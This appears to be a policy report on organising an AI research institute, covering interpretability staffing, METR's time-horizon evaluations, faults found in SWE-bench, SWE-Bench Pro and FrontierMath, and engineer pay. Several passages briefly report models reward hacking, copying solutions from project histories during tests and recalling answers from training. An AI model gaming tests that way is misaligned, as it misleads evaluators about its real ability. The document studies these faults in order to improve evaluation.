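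Testing whether that comparison holds takes open-ended research. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, in May and June 2026. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the paper was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. No one could have planned this work as a pipeline, because no one knew in advance which experiments the questions would require.

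However, the paper is only weak evidence for small independent labs. Slides by Liang (2026), of the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab in Tokyo, list 16 authors from Anthropic and mark three as core contributors. These three resemble a small lab, but they worked inside a company with its own models, computers and engineers. Janelia's group leaders have a similar advantage. A university group of that size could not have done the same work on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

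Some infrastructure also stays useful after methods change. Neuronpedia began with crowdsourced explanations of single neurons and then moved to SAEs. By August 2026, the menu on its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* page listed the Jacobian lens (J-lens) as a new tool. It is too early to know whether the J-lens will last, but Neuronpedia could add it without starting again because it is a general platform. An institute that had hired people only to train SAEs would have found the change much harder.

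### Who should do which step

Staff teams are the best choice for recording and storing activations, hosting large models, moving data and publishing tools. Nearly every method needs these services, so an institute can hire people for them before it knows which method will succeed. Experience also helps with this work, and McDougall's use of older code suggests that it takes less effort over time. AI agents may reduce the number of engineers needed, but someone still has to take responsibility for the system.

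Small investigator-led groups are better placed to invent methods, interpret circuits and design interventions, because they can drop an unsuccessful idea quickly. Each should include at least one engineer, because Anthropic's experience suggests that early experiments and their code change together. The groups should also do their own testing on practical tasks, as Google DeepMind's team did.

Training SAEs and labelling features fall between the two. Both are easy to automate and tempting to scale, but they depend on choosing the right unit. Investigators should run them until the method is proven, and staff should take over after that. Janelia does something similar when it moves a tool from a lab to a project team.

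The best sign that a method is ready would be that people who did not invent it can use it to do something useful, and do it better than with a simple but strong alternative. Marks had found that searching a model's training data was a good way to solve an exercise he had designed to test interpretability, so comparing interpretability methods only with using no method would have been misleading.

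It would also help if separate teams got similar results from the same model, since a pipeline needs a stable product, and if researchers had agreed on a test that can reject a bad result. SAE Bench, announced on the Alignment Forum, is one attempt at such a test, with eight evaluations by Lin, Marks, Nanda and 11 other researchers. SAEs did not clearly meet any of these conditions when Google DeepMind scaled them up in 2024.

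An institute that waits for all this proof could miss a method that only works on large models. Anthropic ran larger experiments as its confidence grew and avoided heavy spending on infrastructure for an idea until it saw some success. An institute could do the same by lending general engineers to a promising project for a fixed period, with a practical test at the end. It would learn whether the method works at scale before hiring specialists whose jobs depend on it.

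## Which structure fits evaluation of AI models?

People who evaluate AI models have a clearer idea of what to measure than interpretability researchers, who still disagree about what to count. Evaluators can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a method of scoring them. Making and running one resembles a brain survey, because both involve repetitive measurement, quality checks and outside users who find mistakes.

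### From writing a task to publishing a score

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) runs one of the best-known AI evaluations. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks come from software engineering and research.

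An evaluation like METR's has seven steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | The work | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Write tasks | Write the instructions, prepare the files and write a program that marks the answer | The instructions leave out something the marking program requires |
| Time people | Pay skilled people to do the tasks against the clock | Nobody finishes a task, so its time is a guess |
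| Set up the model | Connect it to a computer and tools, with fixed limits on what it can use | Different software gives the same model a different score |
| Run it | Have the model attempt every task several times | A computer crash counts as a failure |
| Score it | Mark the attempts and turn the marks into one figure | A statistical slip shifts the scores |
| Check for cheating | Read records of the attempts and look for copied answers | The model finds the solution online or remembers it from training |
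| Publish and maintain | Release scores, correct faults and number the versions | Nobody answers reports of errors |

The steps depend on one another. METR has each model try every task about eight times, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the time t that the task takes a person:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so if the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would come out twice as long.

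### What it costs to time people

Suppose an institute has 30 tasks that each take a skilled person about eight hours, and it wants three people to complete each one. That takes 720 hours, or $72,000 at $100 an hour. If half the attempts fail, and people spend as long on failures as on successes, the cost doubles to $144,000. Thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $360,000 even if every attempt succeeded. The hourly rate may be too low, since METR assumed $150 in another study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

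Asking a researcher to estimate how long a task would take is cheaper than timing someone doing it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR also uses a statistical model of the errors to predict how accurate three timings would be.

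| Source of the time | Spread of the error (standard deviation of the logarithm) | 80% of times fall within a factor of | Range for a task that truly takes eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 2 to 31 hours |
| One person, timed | 0.78 | 2.7 | 3 to 22 hours |
| Three people, timed | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4.5 to 14 hours |

Timing one person on a task is only somewhat better than estimating how long the task takes, and most of the improvement comes from timing several people on the same task. Finding, paying and supervising people with the right skills for every task makes a poor thesis project.

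Critics doubt some of the timings that METR does have. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Testers' motivation may matter too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses a different kind of horizon, considers what would follow if well-paid people could do METR's longest tasks twice as fast. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would then be only 36 minutes, but the post's predicted date for models to match people would move by less than a year. Both criticisms support recruiting a larger and better-paid group of testers, which a standing organisation is better placed to do.

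### Faults that reached the published scores

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The old collection had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks, so the share with measured times fell from 43% to 16% just as long tasks began to matter most.

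The same update shows how much upkeep a benchmark needs. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. It usually removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get the marks without doing the work (reward hacking).

About five weeks later, on 3 March 2026, METR corrected its curve-fitting method, which had included a term that favoured gentle slopes. This term had raised the estimated horizons of strong models, which were near the limit of what the tasks could measure. The correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

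The METR researcher who explained the mistake also tried other reasonable methods and found that most would lower recent models' horizons further. In one test, the researcher edited Claude Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the edited results were better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, so it dropped to 50% success at a longer task length. Running the tasks can be routine, but somebody also has to notice when a standard calculation gives a strange answer.

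Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human checks, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Staff had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

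Outsiders had found some errors earlier. One reader noticed that the first public example problem made no sense as stated, and he thought nobody had reported the error before. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a reply in which the mathematician who wrote the problem thanked him and said that Epoch's site now had the correct formula.

OpenAI found faults in two benchmarks for software engineering. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks it to fix the code, then runs hidden tests on the fix. OpenAI had tried to clean up the original version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

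In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems. Some tests required details missing from the instructions. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed.

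OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and then a researcher decided whether it was broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

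The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because it had been exposed to the answers.

### Why the errors last so long

A broken task is harder to spot than a poor brain recording, because a model that fails a broken task looks the same as one that fails a hard task. Suppose ten tasks in a benchmark of 100 are impossible. If a weak model passes 30 tasks, the impossible ones account for only ten of its 70 failures, or one in seven. If a strong model passes 85, they account for ten of its 15 failures, or two-thirds. Broken tasks therefore distort the comparison most when models are close to the top score.

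AI has made these checks cheaper, and OpenAI says it can now inspect far more evidence. But the engineers marked more SWE-Bench Pro tasks as broken than the agents and researcher did, so an institute that relied on AI review alone would probably miss some faults. With five engineers reviewing each of the 286 flagged tasks, the human part of the audit took at least 1,430 reviews.

Audits also need someone to act on them. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's check of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The outsider reported this on the project's own site, but nobody replied. The estimate is one person's and is lower than OpenAI's, but it suggests the same kind of fault. A project team with paid maintainers would have had someone responsible for answering such reports.

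### Cheating and leaked answers

An evaluation can be faulty because the model was trained on its tasks or answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. The tasks come from public code that AI companies use for training, so the answers could never be kept secret.

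A model can also look up the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private to prevent leaks, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to many of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest set, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

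Once someone has invented a check like this, staff can repeat it for every new model. Inventing it is harder because the person has to imagine how a model or its maker could cheat to get a good score.

### Who does what at METR and the UK institute

METR divides the work among several groups, and many of the people involved are not on its staff. Human contractors do the timed tasks, most of which took them eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If nobody has timed a task, or nobody has finished it, a METR researcher estimates its length and sometimes consults an expert. Outsiders contribute tasks, and a statistician who works with METR part-time has built an alternative version of its model, according to a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

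METR does its own design and analysis. A researcher who worked on the original time-horizon paper explained in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. That was reasonable for a research paper, but the time-horizon chart became a standard reference for the whole industry, and the small number of tasks is now its main weakness. According to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's time-horizon range for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 was five to 66 hours.

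One of the most useful shared tools is Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations. Engineers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed it. METR built its own program, Vivaria, in 2023 but moved to Inspect in January 2026, so its researchers can now concentrate more on tasks and analysis. Improvements the institute makes for its own tests also reach other users.

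Moving to shared software took some care. METR ran five models on its old tasks with both programs.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences are well within METR's wide margins of error, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria when METR compared them task by task. METR thinks Vivaria's instructions and tools happened to suit those two models. When it repeated the comparison for three models on the new tasks, the results were almost the same.

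Staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, found several faults in a shared program called Harbor when they ran SWE-Bench Pro at scale, and submitted fixes, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. They also tested their setup by reproducing a result that OpenAI had published. Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores have sometimes differed from OpenAI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but outsiders cannot tell which. A team that tests every model the same way is useful for this reason alone.

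### A benchmark does not last like an atlas

The Allen Institute's Observatory released its first recordings in 2016, and researchers were still publishing from its data ten years later. Unlike the mouse brain, AI models keep changing, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of its tests, which researchers call saturation.

| Benchmark | Early position | Later position | Time between |
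|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI released it in August 2024 | OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best score of about 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Best score of 23.3% | 80.3% | Eight months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | New in January 2026, with few tasks beyond the latest models | METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 | Ten months |

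FrontierMath Tier 4 was meant to be exceptionally hard. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in between, but those changes cannot account for a rise of about 85 points.

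Old scores can be hard to update as well. In January 2026, METR recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The Allen Institute can reprocess a film from 2016 with new software, but nobody outside the company that made a withdrawn model can run it on a corrected task.

Saturation weakens the argument for hiring a large staff to build one benchmark. By the time the team has written the tasks, timed people doing them and removed the errors, models may already score near the maximum. Timing people takes longer as tasks get longer, so this problem is likely to get worse.

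An institute may still have good reason to employ staff, because the program that runs the tests, the contractors who do the timing and the procedures for checking tasks can all remain useful after any one benchmark is retired. An evaluation team whose job was to produce a series of benchmarks, rather than to defend the current one, could become more efficient with each, as Janelia's GENIE team did with each new sensor.

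### Choosing what to measure

Epoch's next mathematics benchmark combines one specialist's judgement with a routine testing procedure. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, based on difficulty and mathematical interest. Epoch gives each model one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The model has to prove or disprove the claim in Lean, a computer language that checks every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

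Nobody could automate Bloom's selection of the problems, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls "highly subjective". Every later step is uniform, and a full run for one model costs at most $20,400. The set is already becoming less useful, though. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by that autumn, according to an update from Epoch AI (2026), and those solutions may appear in future models' training data.

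Benchmarks also tend to cover tasks that a computer can mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this biases them towards clear-cut tasks, and that models do much worse on the messy work inside companies. METR accepts part of the criticism, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says performance drops substantially when researchers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A pipeline on its own would keep improving the measurement of clear-cut tasks but not of messier work.

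In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research itself. They added tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's researchers marked the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI agents can already search for faults in other people's benchmarks, but on this evidence designing a new one still needs a person.

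### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Some questions about AI models have to be answered before a benchmark exists. In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR to check its claim that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data until 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to figures on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff.

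They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true rate could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They also estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but were much less sure of that.

No fixed procedure could have produced this assessment, because the investigators changed their minds several times about what might slow progress and had to judge how much weight to give informal staff polls, which they treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the public report, and it removed most of what METR thought most useful. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators' judgement, which is easier when a small group of named people takes responsibility for it.

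But the investigators also relied on routine measurement. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one of their main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's test scores for every model it had built, including three better than any the public had seen. They could see the pace change only because someone had given a long series of models comparable tests.

METR's "expenditure horizon" was a smaller exploration of the budget at which an AI agent stops being a cheaper way than a person to improve something. To price human effort, METR interviewed two volunteers from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem, and their horizons were between $0 and $3,300. Two interviews are too few for a standard measure, but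 they were enough to find out whether the idea was worth developing.

### Dividing the work

At present, evaluation suits standing staff better than interpretability does, because more of its steps are the same whatever the test measures. Staff should maintain the software, set up and run the models, recruit and time people, release scores and correct errors. Timing people can suffer when a small organisation has to fit it around research, as happened with METR's long tasks. Staff can also repeat known checks for cheating on every new model.

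Investigators should decide which abilities are worth measuring, design the first version of a test and look for new ways a model could cheat. They should also study new threats, where a few people with good access may learn more in a couple of months than a benchmark could show in a year. If an idea proves useful, they can hand it to staff, as Janelia's labs hand tools to project teams.

Staff-scientist teams and investigator-led labs should share the work of writing tasks. Specialists have to supply the ideas, as Bloom did, but staff should try to break each task before anyone publishes a score. The people who check a task should not be the ones who wrote it. Experts wrote FrontierMath's problems, and three reviewers approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet both still had serious faults.

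Scoring still needs an investigator after the formula is settled, because METR's mistake was in the statistics, not the marking. Investigators should also have the power to retire a benchmark. OpenAI's staff gave up a benchmark the company had helped create, then withdrew their support for its replacement. To make such decisions easier, an institute should promise its evaluation staff a role in the next benchmark before asking them to judge the current one.

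## How could an AI institute keep its engineers, and how many would it need?

The Allen Institute, Janelia and Arc compete for staff mainly with universities and biotechnology companies. An AI institute also has to compete with the companies whose models it studies, and at least one of them pays research engineers about three times what universities do.

### Posted pay

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists a salary of $315,000 to $560,000 a year for someone to build the software that lets researchers record and change a model's activations. METR (2026), the non-profit that measures time horizons, offers $285,548 to $503,116 for a "member of technical staff", who may be a researcher or an engineer. The UK government pays much less, with the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listing £85,000 to £95,000 for most recruits and up to £115,000 for exceptional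 ones.

Universities pay about as much as the British government and hire for shorter periods. Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026) advertises a post of up to three years supporting research across the university's AI laboratory. Stanford University's *Interpretability Research Engineer (1 Year Fixed Term)*, an undated advert that has now closed, offered one year.

| Employer | Job | Posted salary | Length of contract |
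|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability research engineer | $315,000–560,000, plus shares | No end date given |
| METR | Member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | No end date given |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–428,581 | No end date given |
| AI Security Institute | Research engineer or scientist | £85,000–95,000 | No end date given |
| Stanford University | Interpretability research engineer | $126,810–151,461 | One year |
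| Princeton University | Research software engineer | $125,000–140,000 | Up to three years, with possible reappointment |

At $1.30 to the pound, the British salary would be about $110,000 to $124,000. About half of it is a "technical allowance" on top of a civil service base of £44,195. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the allowance is ordinary salary, but its 28.97% pension contribution, worth about £12,800 a year, applies only to the base.

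METR's salary range is about 10% below Anthropic's at both ends. The bigger difference is that Anthropic also offers shares, which METR cannot. Neither organization gives a value for the shares, so the gap in total pay is unknown.

METR has had to raise its offers quickly. It advertised a range of $158,000 to $276,000 in April 2025 and $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026, and its June figures were higher again. These adverts may not describe identical jobs, but both ends of the range rose by about 80% between April 2025 and June 2026. A non-profit can therefore come close to a frontier company's salaries if its donors will pay for them. Princeton's highest salary for its engineer is less than half of METR's lowest.

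### How long do engineers stay?

None of these employers' adverts includes a turnover figure, so we can't tell from the pay they offer whether people stay. Contract length does limit how long they can stay, so a lab that hires on one-year terms and doesn't renew them has to replace everyone every year. By comparison, if an institute stays the same size and a fifth of its engineers leave each year, the average engineer stays five years.

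Short terms also put off the people an institute most needs. METR wants its infrastructure engineer to have at least eight years' experience, and Anthropic looks for five to ten or more. Someone with that record has little reason to move for a one-year post, but small labs often can't afford to offer anything longer. Princeton University's *Research Specialist II* (2026), for example, is a one-year interpretability job in a single neuroscience lab.

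Some people move from AI companies to government, and others move from universities to AI companies. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Joseph Bloom, who helped to direct Neuronpedia in its early days, leads the institute's Model Transparency team. Hao He, who studied AI coding tools at Carnegie Mellon University, has since moved to Microsoft. These examples don't show how common such moves are.

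### What a non-profit or public body can offer

Engineers at an AI company mostly see its own models. The AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models from several companies, and to records of the models' reasoning that the companies do not publish, so it is one of the very few places where an engineer can compare models across companies. It also promises staff the chance to publish, and freedom to try research ideas "without product pressure".

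METR also offers independence. In *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, it tells applicants that it is known for one of the most positive results about AI, the time-horizon trend, and one of the most negative, a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. A company that sells AI tools would find it more awkward to publish the second result.

METR also has an advantage in immigration. The US government caps ordinary H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, and allocates them by lottery. METR can usually sponsor applicants without the lottery because it is a non-profit. For an engineer from abroad, this could matter more than a 10% difference in salary.

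Secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends someone to another organisation, let engineers see new work without changing jobs. The AI Security Institute takes on some staff this way. METR has started to place researchers inside AI companies, where they investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. The host may offer a job to an engineer who does well, so an institute should agree on recruitment rules with the host beforehand.

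These benefits probably help with recruitment, but METR already had most of them when it raised its pay by 80%, so it evidently didn't expect them to be enough.

### One title for scientists and engineers

Bell Labs, one of the models for Janelia, used the title "member of technical staff" for both researchers and engineers. METR now uses it to combine applications for several research and engineering jobs, including research stream lead. The AI Security Institute still describes the two roles separately. Scientists design experiments and are responsible for the evidence, while engineers build the systems that run the experiments. But the institute accepts people anywhere between the two and pays them on the same scale.

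A shared title removes the visible difference in rank between a professor and a technician, but it doesn't make everyone equal. METR's infrastructure engineers have their own title and a maximum salary 15% lower than that of members of technical staff. Its security engineers can earn more than either group. The salary range in METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* is $328,000 to $579,000, about 15% above the range for people who run evaluations. METR therefore seems to pay for scarce skills, whereas the Allen Institute pays its full investigators far more than its staff scientists.

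A future employer also learns very little from the title about what someone did, but contribution notes can help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) marks two of its 24 authors as equal contributors and five as core team members, which shows who led the project but not who wrote the software. The detailed statement in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper is much more useful to an engineer looking for a job.

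AI employers also depend less on author lists than university biology departments do, because they can test applicants directly. METR usually sets one to three work tests and would ideally follow them with a one-to-four-week trial. The AI Security Institute uses a technical assessment and accepts blog posts and other public work as evidence. Anthropic does not require its interpretability engineers to have research experience.

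An engineer who is always a middle author can therefore still show a new employer what they can do. This solves much of biology's credit problem for people who stay in AI, but not for those who apply for faculty jobs.

### Does AI-written code reduce the need for engineers?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and a large share of AI-led work doesn't show how many engineers a project still needs.

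*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that question. The study covered 802 developers at a mid-sized software company where the chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they are added. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

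AI does not explain all of that increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to allow for company-wide changes. In their main estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

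multiplier = e^(0.11 + 0.27) ≈ 1.46

Here 0.11 is the immediate gain and 0.27 is the gain from accumulated use by April 2026. The second figure is less certain because developers may use more AI when they are busy, rather than getting more done because they use AI. Two other methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

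The gain was also larger in newer code, at about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. A new institute would write most of its code from scratch, so it might gain more at first and less as its systems age.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. Developers did not reverse changes at a higher rate, but that would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

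*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar trend in code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. For developers who run many AI agents, the share of pull requests that another person had reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. This is more worrying in research than in most commercial software, because customers will complain about a broken button, but a mistake in an evaluation can produce a believable score that nobody questions.

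More code doesn't always lead to more finished software either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article.

### What agents can do in research

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

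The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research was poor. The original authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

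Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it attempted one of the questions, but stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also list cases where agents beat experts at tasks that a program can score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Agents are therefore already useful for well-defined engineering, but a person still needs to choose what to build and decide whether to abandon it.

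Employers are still looking for engineers. In 2026 Anthropic told applicants that engineering had become a bottleneck for its interpretability work. METR said it needed to be able to run many more evaluations than before. The AI Security Institute now expects both scientists and engineers to supervise AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work, so the job is changing.

### Sixty people, organised three ways

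Suppose an AI institute has 60 people and wants to build interpretability tools for several large models. The job needs 20 engineers for a year.

In the first version, the institute has ten labs of six, each with a leader, three researchers and two engineers. The second is a single team of 40 engineers and 20 scientists and managers. The third has five labs like those in the first, plus a staff of 24 engineers and six managers and other specialists.

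| | Ten labs of six | One team of sixty | Five labs and thirty staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 | 40 | 34, including 24 on the staff |
| Who has to agree to the job | All ten lab leaders | The director | The head of the staff team |
| Engineers left for other work | None | 20 | Four on the staff and ten in the labs |
| Research questions | Ten, but no engineers to help with them | A few, which the director chooses | Five |

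The ten labs have exactly enough engineers to finish the work in a year, but only if every leader gives up both of their engineers for the whole year. If three leaders refused, the other 14 engineers would need about 17 months, even if the work could be divided perfectly among them. The International Brain Laboratory's independent labs agreed on a shared project, but they still needed central engineers.

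A single team can start work immediately. Anthropic works in much this way and describes itself as one team on a few large research efforts. An institute organized like this would have fewer people free to pursue ideas the director doubts, which is risky when a method may go out of date as quickly as sparse autoencoders did.

The mixed institute can do the job and keep pursuing five independent questions, but only four staff engineers would be left to maintain the computers, run evaluations and help the labs. Arc's staff face similar conflicts.

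Departures would also affect the three versions differently. If each engineer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a lab with two engineers has a 4% chance of losing both. Across ten labs, the chance that at least one lab loses both is about one in three. A staff team of 24 would lose about five people, leaving about 19 who know the systems.

### How agents change the numbers

If agents make every engineer 1.46 times as productive, the job needs about 14 engineers instead of 20. It would need 18 with a 14% gain and 10 if output doubled. These figures don't account for the lighter review that came with the gains at the company He and colleagues studied.

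Suppose reviewing takes up four of the 20 years of work, and the institute wants people to keep doing it as carefully as before. Agents then speed up only the other 16:

16 / 1.46 + 4 ≈ 15 engineers

Ten separate labs would still need the agreement of at least eight leaders. The mixed institute gains more, because nine of its staff engineers would be free instead of four. Its labs might also ask for less help, since agents can now do much of the routine engineering that a small group once had to hand off.

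Much better agents would weaken the case for a large building team. If the job needed only four engineers, two labs could share it. The institute would still need staff to keep shared systems running, answer outside users and check code that no lab is responsible for. That work outlasts any one project and depends on people who know the systems well, so it is the strongest reason to offer engineers long contracts.

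On these assumptions, I would choose the mixed structure but hire about 20 staff engineers at first instead of 24, with 15 for the large job and five for everything else. The institute could leave the other four posts open for a year to see how much its own engineers gain from agents. Including the ten in the labs, it would start with 30 engineers, whose salaries would total about $11.8 million a year at the middle of METR's range, or $4 million at the middle of Princeton's.

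The AI tools would cost far less. In April 2026, developers at the company He and colleagues studied each used an average of $856 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, the tools would cost about $310,000 a year for 30 engineers. Leaving four posts open would save about $1.6 million at METR's rates, and the institute could spend some of that on keeping its current engineers.
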